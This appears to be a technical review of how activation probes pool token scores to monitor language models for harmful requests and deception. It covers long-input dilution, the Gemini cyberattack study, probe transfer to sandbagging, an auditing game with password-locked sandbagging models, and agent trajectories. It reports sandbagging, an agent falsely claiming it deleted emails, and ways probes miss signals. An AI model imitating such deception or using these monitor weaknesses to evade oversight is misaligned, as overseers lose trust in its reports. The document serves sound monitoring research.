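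They also trained the same type of probe with one label per conversation. The probes trained on chunk labels were better at locating harmful requests and harmful assistance in all three comparisons, while those trained on conversation labels were better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm. A monitor that has to intervene at the right moment therefore needs different labels from one that selects finished conversations for review.

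Chunk labels would be harder to produce for deception, because marking the sentence in which a model lies requires knowing what the model believes. Whole-response labels are easier to obtain, for example by instructing a model to lie. But if the model's written reasoning mentions the instruction, a probe trained with a loss that favours the highest-scoring windows can fit the labels by detecting that mention, without learning to detect the lie.

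## Inputs much longer than the training examples

Developers usually train probes on short texts, which are easier to label and store, but a monitor may have to process much longer inputs. A user can paste several code repositories into a prompt, and some models accept a million tokens. Moderate increases in length seem to do little harm. The best probes of McKenzie and colleagues still worked on medical reports about eight times as long as the training messages. But when inputs are hundreds of times longer than the training examples, averaging loses the signal and taking the maximum causes false alarms.

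### How averages lose the signal

Suppose we add honest text around the ten-token lie in response A until the response is 2,000 or 20,000 tokens long. The attention probe in the table uses the query from the earlier example, which scores 3 on the lie and 0 elsewhere.

| Rule | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.75 | −0.975 | −0.998 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 3.43 | 1.14 | −0.65 |
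| Attention | 1.57 | −0.54 | −0.95 |
| Highest 10-token window | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The scores from the first three rules approach −1, the score of a response without a lie. Under softmax pooling, the lie's share of the weight falls from 89% to 7%.

Uneven weights therefore delay dilution but don't prevent it. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores entering a softmax stay within fixed limits, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. In one experiment, a network learned to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharply focused at those sizes but spread out over larger sets. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) shows that the score an item needs to keep the softmax focused on it grows without limit as n increases. To keep 89% of the weight at 20,000 tokens, the lying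 tokens in A would have to score about 8.7 instead of 4.

One remedy is to lower the temperature as the input grows. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tested this on a task with tables of cards. A temperature tuned for 8 cards failed at 48 or more, and one tuned for 32 failed at 256 or more. A temperature that fell with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

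For the toy responses, lowering the temperature from 1 at 200 tokens to 0.535 at 20,000 tokens brings A's score back up to 3.26. But the lower temperature also makes the rule behave more like a maximum, so a 20,000-token version of B, the innocent response with one alarming keyword, scores 3.73.

Length can also change the scale of the scores without burying any signal. Some probes compare two texts that are identical up to the final token. The earlier activations are the same in both, so the difference between the two means is

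(x_L⁺ − x_L⁻)/L

where L is the number of tokens and x_L⁺ and x_L⁻ are the final activations. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that averaging adds nothing here except a division by length, so a probe fitted to claims of one length is wrongly scaled for claims of another. Reading only the final token raised AUROC by 0.022 for difference-of-means probes.

### How maxima raise false alarms

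Max pooling preserves a high token score however long the response is, but each additional innocent token adds another chance of a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the chance that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. *SentGuard* (2026), a monitor that checks a response sentence by sentence, likewise counts a safe response as a false positive if the monitor flags it even once.

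If each innocent token has an independent probability p of crossing the threshold, the false-alarm rate for n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−np)

If each token in a benign input independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, the monitor will falsely flag 0.5% of 500-token inputs, 63% of 100,000-token inputs and over 99.99% of million-token inputs. Keeping the rate at 0.5% for 100,000 tokens requires reducing the chance per token to about 1 in 20 million. If token scores follow a normal distribution, that means raising the threshold from 4.3 to 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. Scores with more extreme outliers would need a larger increase. Raising the threshold would also make the monitor miss more weak signals.

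Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so high scores tend to come in clusters. Statisticians measure this with the extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1. As *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020) explains, crossings of a high threshold arrive in clusters with an average size of 1/θ, and the maximum of n values behaves like the maximum of θn independent ones. The false-alarm rate becomes

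1 − exp(−θnp)

If crossings come in clusters of ten, θ is 0.1, and the rate for 100,000 tokens falls from 63% to 9.5%.

This reduction disappears if the operator sets the threshold by the share of short responses that raise an alarm. Clustering would also lower the false-alarm rate for 500-token responses, from 0.5% to 0.05%, so an operator who accepts 0.5% would choose a lower threshold. A 100,000-token text would contain 200 times as many clusters as a 500-token response, so its false-alarm rate would return to 63%.

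Correlation over longer distances can affect the false-alarm rate even in very long documents. The formula requires distant parts of a text to be nearly independent, and *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) discusses how hard θ is to define when the statistics change along the sequence. Both problems arise in real documents. For example, if only a tenth of documents, perhaps those about computer security, ever produce false alarms, the overall rate can never exceed 10%, however long the documents are.

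An operator can estimate local clustering from harmless inputs. *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026) gives a formula that needs only the gaps τ between successive crossings:

θ = 2(average of τ)²/(average of τ²)

Low false-alarm rates on short texts provide little assurance about much longer ones. *SingProbe Technical Report* gives false-alarm rates of 0.04% and 0.01% for its response monitor on two models, averaged over five sets of harmless questions such as mathematics and programming problems. If the risk accumulated independently along the text, 0.04% would become 33% for texts 1,000 times as long. Testing on harmless inputs of the expected length is more direct than this calculation and doesn't depend on its assumptions.

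Requiring several consecutive tokens to cross the threshold removes isolated false alarms. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested runs of 1, 16 and 64 tokens, each with a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Longer runs allowed a lower threshold, so the probes flagged more of the relevant tokens. But the first alarm came no earlier, because the monitor could raise an alarm only at the end of a run.

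### The Gemini study

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most extensive test of pooling on long inputs, in which they looked for cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly all of their 3,175 training examples were single short prompts, and the short attacks were under 10,000 tokens.

The researchers made long test prompts by combining short requests with code from GitHub repositories. The harmless prompts used real coding requests and averaged more than 900,000 tokens with the code added. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A 200-token request would make up about 0.02% of such a prompt, so its tokens would have to score 4,500 points above the rest to raise the mean by 1.

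The researchers chose both the threshold and the best of each probe's 100 training runs on separate validation data, which contained no long prompts. Their measure of error combines three averages:

error = (5 × missed attacks + 2 × false alarms on harmless security prompts + 50 × false alarms on ordinary prompts)/57

The weight of 50 reflects how rare real attacks are. The measure covers nine test sets, and only two of them contain long prompts.

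### MultiMax and rolling-window attention

The study introduced two pooling rules for long inputs. In both, a small neural network first converts each activation x_t into a shorter vector y_t. MultiMax then scores every token with several learned vectors v₁ to v_H, one for each head, and adds up the highest score of each:

S = max over t of (v₁·y_t) + … + max over t of (v_H·y_t)

Different heads can take their maximum from different tokens, as in Fujikawa and Sato's hallucination detector. Extra text can never lower the sum of these maxima, so harmless code cannot hide an attack. But harmless text can raise the sum, and the increase grows with the number of heads. If each head's token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the expected maximum per head rises from about 3.0 for 500 tokens to about 4.8 for 900,000. The sum rises by about 18 with ten heads and 36 with twenty.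 Correlation between tokens would make the real increase smaller.

Rolling-window attention combines attention with the rule of McKenzie and colleagues that takes the highest average over a short window. For a window of ten tokens ending at t, one head computes

v̄_t = Σ exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j)/Σ exp(q·y_j)

where both sums run over those ten tokens only. The probe then takes the highest value over all windows. Text outside the window never enters the denominator, so it cannot dilute the signal.

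The learned weights also help with passages shorter than the window. If the lie in A were only two tokens long, a plain ten-token average would score it 0, while attention with the query used above would score it 3.2. How well the weights protect against innocent keywords depends on the query. The keyword in B scores −0.4 if the query does not weight it heavily, but 3.1 if the query weights it as heavily as the lie.

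### Results on million-token prompts

All rates in the table are percentages. The first two results columns are for long prompts, and the last column is the error measure for all nine test sets.

| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long | False alarms, short | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | 99.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| EMA, same kind of probe | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.0 | 8.6 |
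| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Trained with attention, used with MultiMax | 0.0 | 44.0 | 1.9 | 21.9 |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.4 | 7.8 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.1 | 1.1 | 38.1 |
| Rolling-window attention | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Attention trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The mean and attention probes raised almost no false alarms on long prompts because they rarely raised any alarm at all. The paper says attention suffers from "overtriggering" on long inputs, but its results show the opposite problem.

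The clearest evidence about pooling comes from the two probes trained with attention, which differed only in how they combined token scores at inference. Changing that step cut missed attacks from 87.9% to zero but raised false alarms from zero to 44.0%. The harmful request evidently still produced high token scores in a million-token prompt, but averaging hid them.

The EMA caught nearly all the long attacks, but false alarms rose from 1.0% on short prompts to 13.6% on long ones, as expected if each long prompt had about 14 independent chances to trigger a false alarm. Even if the short prompts were 10,000 tokens long, the long ones would have 90 times as many, so either false alarms cluster in certain prompts or repository code triggers fewer of them than users' own words. For MultiMax with 20 heads, the equivalent number of chances is about 150, so length alone doesn't determine how fast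 false alarms grow.

Rolling-window attention avoided both failures. Its percentages correspond to 7 missed attacks out of 231 and 10 false alarms out of 812 harmless prompts, compared with 4 and 110 for the EMA probe. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the windows, because the probes also differ in design and training. The EMA probe is linear and learned from plain averages, while rolling-window attention has a neural network and ten heads, and was trained with the windows in place.

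### How firm the ranking is

The overall ranking depends heavily on the weights in the error measure. One percentage point of false alarms on long prompts adds 25 times as much to the error as one point of missed long attacks. Plain attention therefore has a lower error than ten-head MultiMax (3.5% versus 5.4%), even though it misses most long attacks.

Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. With the original weights, rolling-window attention has a higher threshold and misses 10.0% of long attacks instead of 3.0%, but its false alarm rate on long prompts falls from 1.2% to 0.4%. An operator with different priorities could reasonably choose a different threshold or even a different rule.

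The top three probes were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers repeatedly resampled the 100 training runs for each method and compared the runs that would have been selected from each sample. Rolling-window attention beat the best design from an automated search in 51% of these comparisons and a version of itself with MultiMax scoring in 48%. It beat plain attention in more than 99.6% and the mean and the EMA in all of them. This procedure accounts for variation between training runs but not for the uncertainty from having only 231 long attacks.

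No rule performed best on every test. Rolling-window attention missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, while the EMA missed 14%. But the EMA flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for rolling-window attention.

On the 12 public datasets, which have no such shift, plain attention tied for best with a design from the automated search. MultiMax and rolling-window attention had median AUROCs only about 0.005 lower. A developer who expects inputs like the training examples has little reason to prefer a windowed rule, but would lose little accuracy by using one.

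### Training on long prompts

An attention probe can handle long prompts if it trains on them. Kramár and colleagues reduced the share of long attacks their probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3% this way, with a false alarm rate of 1.2%. Softmax weights have to spread out as the input grows without limit, but a large enough gap between query scores can keep them concentrated up to any fixed length. For a 200-token request to get half the weight in a 900,000-token prompt, its query scores have to be about 8.4 higher than those of the other tokens. Training on short examples does little to produce such a gap.

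Training on long examples cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. A single layer's activations for a million tokens take up about 16 gigabytes if each activation has 8,192 numbers stored at two bytes each. The full set of long examples didn't fit in the memory of the researchers' processors, so they had to keep moving data in and out during training. Probes with rolling-window attention had similar error rates when trained only on short examples.

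### Automated search and deferral to a larger model

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The two designs they chose for further tests both resembled MultiMax. The final design uses both the lowest and highest values of each feature. It missed 4.8% of long attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7% on long prompts.

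That result is weaker evidence that a probe can generalise from short prompts to long ones, because the scores that guided AlphaEvolve's search included errors on some long prompts, although it trained each candidate on short ones. The researchers later retrained the chosen designs on the final training set, but long prompts had still influenced which designs were chosen.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model that reads the prompt. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and sends the rest of the prompts to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

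Deferring to a larger model doesn't help when a probe gives long attacks very low scores, because those prompts never reach the larger model. Long attacks are also difficult for the language models themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.4% and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4%.

In the paper's main results, one version of rolling-window attention had an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. These results don't support the claim in the paper's text that this version outperformed all the language models. With the original weights, ordinary rolling-window attention had a slightly lower error than Pro, at 0.88% compared with 0.94%.

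### MultiMax on other models

In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) tested MultiMax on open-weight models. They inserted text with personal information into half of a set of documents, cut all the documents to 2,048 tokens, and trained probes on Qwen3.5-9B to detect which ones contained the inserted text. On 100 test documents, a neural network applied to the mean activation was 72% accurate, while MultiMax was 100% accurate. The mean probe used the model's last layer and MultiMax used a middle one, so pooling may not explain the whole gap. The training and test documents were the same length, so this experiment tested dilution, not a change in length.

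A pooling rule that works on long inputs can still fail when inputs differ in other ways. When Zhang and colleagues trained MultiMax on one collection of safe and unsafe prompts and tested it on another, its accuracy fell from 80.5% to 69.0%, the same accuracy as a simpler probe that uses only the last token.

### Long prompts and long deceptive responses

Kramár and colleagues monitored only users' prompts and left probes on model responses to future work. This matters for averaging because nearly all the tokens in the long attacks they tested are uninformative, coming from repository code unrelated to the harmful request. If deception instead leaves traces throughout a response, extra length makes the average more reliable.

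Apollo Research's deception probe was trained on sentence fragments and works reasonably well on whole responses, but no one has shown that a deception probe works on a response of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The calculation for maxima applies to both prompts and responses, because false alarms depend only on the benign tokens. For deception, researchers could measure missed lies by placing the same lie in otherwise honest reports of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 tokens, and false alarms by testing the probe on fully honest reports of the same lengths.

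## Changes of format, style and kind of deception

The responses a monitor scores can differ from its training examples in format, style and kind of deception, as well as in length. For example, a probe trained on role-played lies may have to score answers to exam questions, or a report written in slang. A different pooling rule can correct some of the resulting errors. Other errors come from the direction w that the probe has learned, and no way of combining its token scores will correct them.

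### From role-play to sandbagging

In 2026 an independent researcher tested how well deception probes carry over between three datasets released by Apollo Research: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. Apollo's probe had detected sandbagging well on a 70-billion-parameter model. The researcher ran that model's responses through five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and averaged the activations over each response. The probes had mean AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on, but averaged 0.468 on the other two datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

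Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.157 to 0.273, so they usually ranked the honest answer as more deceptive. Reversing the sign of every score would have given 0.73 to 0.84, but an operator would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know the sign was wrong.

The researcher suspected that the difference in format was the cause. The role-play responses are free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers surrounded by reasoning and tags, all of which a whole-response average includes. To test this, the researcher replaced each sandbagging response with the fixed sentence "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the option originally chosen. The follow-up then compared averaging over the whole response with averaging over its final four tokens, on 912 answers. The table shows AUROC.

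| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same change of format helped one rule and hurt the other. The two effects differ by 0.400 (95% confidence interval 0.350 to 0.448).

The researcher chose this comparison in advance, which guards against picking whichever window gives the most striking result. Exploratory work on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B came first, and the Llama data favoured the four-token window. The researcher then fixed the measure and ran the test on Llama-3.2-3B, which had played no part in designing the follow-up. A later correction to how the code assembled some training responses barely changed the difference, which became 0.395.

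The effect is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it is a poor argument for reading the final four tokens. AUROC on the original responses rose from 0.221 to 0.577, but only the 0.077 above 0.5 is evidence of detection. When a probe ranks responses backwards, anything that weakens its signal raises its AUROC, and removing the signal altogether would raise it to 0.5.

The researcher also trained a separate probe for each rule, using role-play activations pooled by that rule. The two rows of the table therefore differ in both the probe's learned direction and the tokens it reads. Scoring each probe under both rules would have separated the two effects.

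The labels are also a problem, because the fixed sentence removes the reasoning that graders had used to decide whether an answer was deceptive, and "my answer is B" isn't deceptive by itself. Any remaining evidence must come from traces of the question and instructions in the activations. The questions also came from two sources, a general knowledge exam (MMLU) and a test of dangerous knowledge (WMDP). Only 21 of the deceptive answers were to MMLU questions, and only 29 of the honest ones were to WMDP questions, so knowing the source alone gives an AUROC of 0.946. A probe that happened to score dangerous subjects low would seem to rank deception backwards. The opposite effects of the template also appeared within each source, but the groups were small, so this is weak evidence against that explanation.

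The confirmatory test covers one small model and one template. In the exploratory work on Gemma-2-9B, the template made almost no difference to the whole-response average. Removing only the tags did not help much, so they are probably not the main cause of the reversed ranking.

### Telling a pooling fault from a fault in the direction

Suppose that a new kind of deception shifts every token's activation by the same vector δ. A linear probe with weights w then changes each token's score by w·δ. The mean, the maximum, the highest window average and the softmax-weighted average also change by w·δ, because adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. If w·δ is negative, all these rules lower the scores of deceptive responses by the same amount, so switching between them cannot correct a ranking that the shift has reversed.

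If the lie were short and the ten lying tokens in response A scored −6 instead of +4, the response's mean would be −1.25, which is lower than the honest response's mean of −1. Its maximum and its highest ten-token average would both be −1, the same as for the honest response. Switching from the mean to the maximum would therefore raise the AUROC from below 0.5 to about 0.5, but the probe still wouldn't detect any lies.

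Formatting can cause errors that are easier to repair. Suppose tags and restated answer options score +2 in any response, ordinary tokens score −1 and tokens in a lie score +4. An honest 100-token answer that is half formatting averages +0.5. A dishonest 100-token answer with ten formatting tokens and ten tokens in a lie averages −0.2. The mean ranks the two wrongly because it includes formatting tokens, which are unrelated to honesty. Masking those tokens changes the averages to −1 and −0.44, which is the right order, without any change to the direction w.

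One way to tell these faults apart is to keep the pooling rule and train a second probe on the new kind of data. If the second probe succeeds, the pooled activations contained the evidence and the first probe had learned the wrong direction. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B, averaging over the response throughout. They trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging and on two parts of the insider trading scenario. In one, the model decides whether to report its use of inside information. In the other, it has already hidden that use and must confirm or deny it.

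The role-play probe carried over fairly well to the confirmation test, with an AUROC of 0.874. The other two tests were harder:

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on the test's own kind of data | 0.936 | 0.869 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

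The components are principal components, the directions along which the averaged role-play activations vary most. Yoo and Skapars kept the top 100. For the third row, they added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved detection on labelled test data, but they still learned the weights from role-play alone. About 14 components were enough. Averaging had therefore preserved most of the evidence, and the role-play probe had weighted the wrong components.

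An operator without labelled sandbagging examples can't choose components this way. For the fourth row, GPT-5-mini read the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the contrast would hold elsewhere. This recovered 78% of the possible gain on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. GPT-5-mini described two of the components that the role-play probe relied on most as contrasting denial with admission, partly through words like "No" and "Yes". Multiple-choice answers usually don't contain a denial or an admission.

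The sandbagging figures may overstate the performance of the probes that had access to sandbagging labels. If the source of a question nearly determines the label, as in the 912 answers above, a probe can score well by recognising the subject. The insider trading result is stronger evidence that the probe's direction was at fault.

The two experiments also got very different results with the same pooling rule. Both averaged over the response, used Llama-3.1-8B, and trained probes on role-play and tested them on sandbagging, but one found an AUROC of 0.157 and the other 0.606. They read different layers, scaled the activations differently and had different numbers of honest and deceptive examples after grading. Together, these differences shifted the AUROC by more than twice as much as changing the template did under either pooling rule.

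Bajwa and Poesio found that all five of their probes, whatever the pooling rule, did worse on Roleplaying than on AI Liar. They suggest this is because only the system prompt makes a reply deceptive in AI Liar, as in their training data. A probe trained on such data may learn to detect the effect of an instruction without being able to detect the effect of a false answer.

### How a direction can point the wrong way

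Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, argues that a probe can rank lies below honest answers for a simpler reason than the model having hidden or lost the truth. In a controlled game, the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival.

On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same. A probe trained only on these trials cannot learn which of the two it is meant to detect. On rival trials the two are opposites, so a probe that has learned to track the prescribed answer ranks the truth backwards. For any such probe,

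AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu used rewards to train a Gemma-2-9B model until it lied on every rival trial tested. Probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, while probes trained on both ally and rival trials reached 1.000 on the same activations. Both sets of probes used only the last token before the answer, so pooling played no part in either result.

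The mixed training set was also about twice as large, and it included labelled lies that an operator may not have. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may also have read a stored copy of it. The experiment still shows that activations can contain the correct answer even when a probe's AUROC is near zero.

Jayabahu trained one probe on a standard prompt and another on a reworded one. On the reworded prompt, both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the first had an AUROC of 0.986 and the second 0.080. Two probes that pass the same check can therefore disagree almost completely on new data. When a researcher trains a new probe for each pooling rule, a gap of 0.4 between whole responses and final tokens may reflect this kind of difference between probes rather than the choice of tokens.

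Learned directions sometimes carry over to new kinds of data. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Qwen3 models that often answer falsely, but sometimes truthfully, about subjects censored in China, such as the Tiananmen protests. Nobody had trained these models to lie for an experiment. Linear probes trained on unrelated data about truthfulness detected the false answers about as accurately as the model did when asked to classify its own answers, and with less computation. The answers contain factual claims, as the probes' training data presumably did, so this shift is smaller than one from dialogue to deliberately failed exam questions.

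### Changes of style

A lie's style can also change while its content stays the same. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on four of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. System prompts told the models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. A logistic regression classified each response from the activation at its final token. With plain wording, the AUROC was at least 0.998 on every model.

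Kumar next tested the probes on eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm. Performance collapsed, most of all on the largest model. Kumar then trained new probes on the plain data plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Training data | Test styles | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain only | All eight | 0.759 | 0.485 |
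| Plain and four styles | The same four | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Plain and four styles | The other four | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Every probe in the table read only the final token, so the recovery came from the training data, not from pooling. The final token's activation contained the evidence even in unfamiliar styles, but a probe trained on plain answers had learned a direction that didn't isolate it. Kumar did not test other pooling rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether averaging would have been less fragile. There is no strong reason to expect that it would, because pirate talk affects words throughout a response and could shift their scores in the same direction.

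The first and last rows also cover different sets of styles. On the 4B model, the four styles left out of training could have been the easier ones, in which case the table overstates the gain. That is much less plausible for the 27B model, whose average over all eight styles was no better than guessing.

Style-varied training may have made the probes better at detecting instructions to lie rather than lies themselves. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction. The probes gave these responses high scores too, which is an error for a monitor meant to detect false answers but not for one meant to detect the instruction. Kumar also left sandbagging out of the main tests because the models too rarely complied when told to underperform. The recovery is therefore good evidence about changes in wording, but it provides no evidence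 about whether probes generalise from role-play to sandbagging.

Probes trained on one kind of deception also did badly on others. To check whether the cause was reading the wrong layer, Kumar retrained the probes on the old kind of deception at the layer that worked best for the new kind. AUROC fell slightly, by 0.048 on the 12B model and 0.028 on the 27B model. The problem was therefore the direction the probes had learned, as in the work of Yoo and Skapars.

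### An audit of sandbagging models

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested probes on models built to deceive an auditor. In December 2025 they reported a game between two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed. A blue team had to work out which ones, without knowing how the red team had made them.

Cedar, one of the red team's two sandbagging models, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt began with a secret password. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, it scored 75% without the password and 90% with it. The other sandbagging model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. Two of the three harmless models had odd habits meant to mislead the blue team. One of them, Baobab, overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions,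 as did Oak.

The blue team trained its probes much as Apollo had, with instructions to play an honest or dishonest character. It built probes for a middle layer and the final layer of every model and relied mostly on the final layer, in case the red team had altered only the last few layers. In the published comparison, the score of a response is the mean over its tokens, shifted to make different models comparable:

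adjusted score = mean token score − m(model) + m(reference)

Here m is the median score on a control set of harmless conversations, and the reference is a small Llama model that the blue team knew to be harmless.

On Cedar, the probes did better than reading transcripts. The blue team checked Cedar's answers by hand and with automated tools and found nothing suspicious, because the mistakes looked like those of an honest, weaker model. The deception probes produced raised scores for Cedar on many tasks, at both layers. In later analysis, the scores were lower when the password unlocked Cedar's full ability.

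The difference remained after the researchers controlled for which questions Cedar had answered correctly. This suggests that the evidence was not only in the wrong answers, and averaging preserves this kind of evidence. Tic-tac-toe was an odd exception, since the probes tended to score Cedar as more deceptive in games where it played well than in games where it blundered.

The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. Before it was allowed to retrain the models, it put the chance of sandbagging at only 25% for Cedar and at more than 90% for each of the three harmless models. It classified one model out of five correctly. In an easier trial game, reading transcripts had exposed a sandbagging model whose errors were plainly deliberate, such as needlessly subtracting one from a result. The probes' advantage on Cedar therefore depended partly on how well the red team had disguised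 the errors.

### False alarms and control data

Baobab's double negatives and repeated options set off the probes, as the red team had expected. Averaging offers little protection against a habit that recurs throughout a response. If 80 of 400 tokens repeat the options and each scores 3 points above the rest, the mean rises by 0.6, more than twice the rise caused by the lie in response A. A maximum would do even worse, because a single double negative could trigger it.

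Repeated options are easy to recognise, so a mask could exclude them from pooling as part of the remedy. Double negatives are harder to mask because they can occur anywhere and also change the activations of the words that follow. The blue team could see which phrases set off the probes but found no clean way to correct the scores. Taylor and colleagues did not compare pooling rules, so it is unknown whether a better one would have cleared Baobab.

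Oak's failure looks more like a fault in the probe direction. The probes scored it no higher when it was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked it. The blue team checked for this by telling each model to underperform and watching whether the probe scores rose as accuracy fell. Oak's scores did not rise, so the team disregarded its probes. A model can also fail a hacking exercise without making any false statement, which is one reason the red team had expected deception probes to struggle there.

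The blue team's small set of control conversations added to its suspicion of Maple, a harmless model that sometimes switched languages. Maple's final-layer scores on the test questions were high compared with its scores on those conversations. The researchers later used the larger and more varied Alpaca collection as the control, which changed the value subtracted after pooling but not Maple's responses or token scores, and the difference disappeared.

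Developers want control conversations that resemble the test, so that differences in format and subject cancel out. But the closer the resemblance, the harder it is to be sure that the model isn't sandbagging on the control conversations too. If it is, subtracting the control score hides evidence of deception. For example, a model that averages −0.4 on the test and −1 on the control has a difference of 0.6, but if deceptive activations raise its control score to −0.5, the difference falls to 0.1. Subtracting a median after pooling can correct a constant offset between models, but it cannot recover a difference that is also present in the control data.

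The game's rules barred the red team from training its models against such probes, because models trained against a monitor can learn to lower the monitor's scores.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend building a separate probe for each kind of deception instead of looking for a universal one. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried this for sandbagging. They had the small Llama model answer questions with and without instructions to underperform, trained probes on those transcripts, and again averaged over tokens. The new probes scored Cedar higher than the reference model on hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe, but not on BIG-Bench Hard, where Cedar was also sandbagging. They missed Oak entirely. Overall they were about as useful as the deception probes, even though they were trained on examples of sandbagging. Those examples came from a model following an explicit instruction to do badly,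 while Cedar and Oak had learned to imitate a weaker model and may not have represented this as deliberate failure.

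## Agents that act over many turns

An AI agent works in a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, and reads what the tool returns, until it reports back to the user. Each pass through the loop is a turn (or step), and the record of the run is a trajectory. In *AgentDecept*, whose agents handle email, shopping and payments in simulated apps, trajectories average 16 turns. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested agents on system administration, where honest runs of the largest Qwen model averaged 78 steps.

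### Pooling within a turn and across turns

A trajectory monitor first pools the token scores within each turn into a turn score, then pools the turn scores into a verdict on the whole trajectory. The two steps can use different rules. The table shows two trajectories, each with 30 turns of 200 tokens. In each trajectory, every token in 29 of the turns scores −1, and the remaining turn is one of the toy responses.

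| Within a turn | Across turns | With A (ten-token lie) | With B (innocent keyword) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | −0.992 | −0.999 |
| Mean | Maximum | −0.75 | −0.97 |
| Maximum | Mean | −0.83 | −0.80 |
| Maximum | Maximum | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 10-token window | Maximum | 4.0 | −0.4 |

If a probe's scores are averaged within each turn and the maximum is taken across turns, a lie's score is diluted only by the other tokens in the same turn. This helps most when the agent lies in a short message. If the ten lying tokens made up a whole turn, such as a claim that all tests passed, that turn would average 4.

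Many of the tokens in a trajectory come from tools, and activations on them reflect the content of the tool output more than the model's decisions. In a turn with 200 tokens from the model and 1,800 from a file about fraud, if the file's tokens average −0.9, an honest turn averages −0.91. A turn with the lie from response A and an ordinary file averages −0.975, so the honest turn has the higher, more suspicious score. Masking the tool output removes this problem from the average.

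Deception by an agent can also depend on several turns. In one *AgentDecept* run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email searches, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every thread the user wanted gone. Only the earlier failure makes the report false, so a score for that turn can catch the deception only if the activations at the report reflect that failure. Agents also sometimes correct a false statement later. The benchmark's labels take corrections into account, but a maximum over turns stays high after a correction.

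### How false alarms compound

False alarms compound over turns as they do over tokens. If each of K harmless turns independently raises an alarm with probability p, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 2% false-alarm rate per turn, about 45% of harmless 30-turn trajectories raise an alarm. Keeping that share at 1% would require a rate per turn of about 0.033%, or one turn in 3,000.

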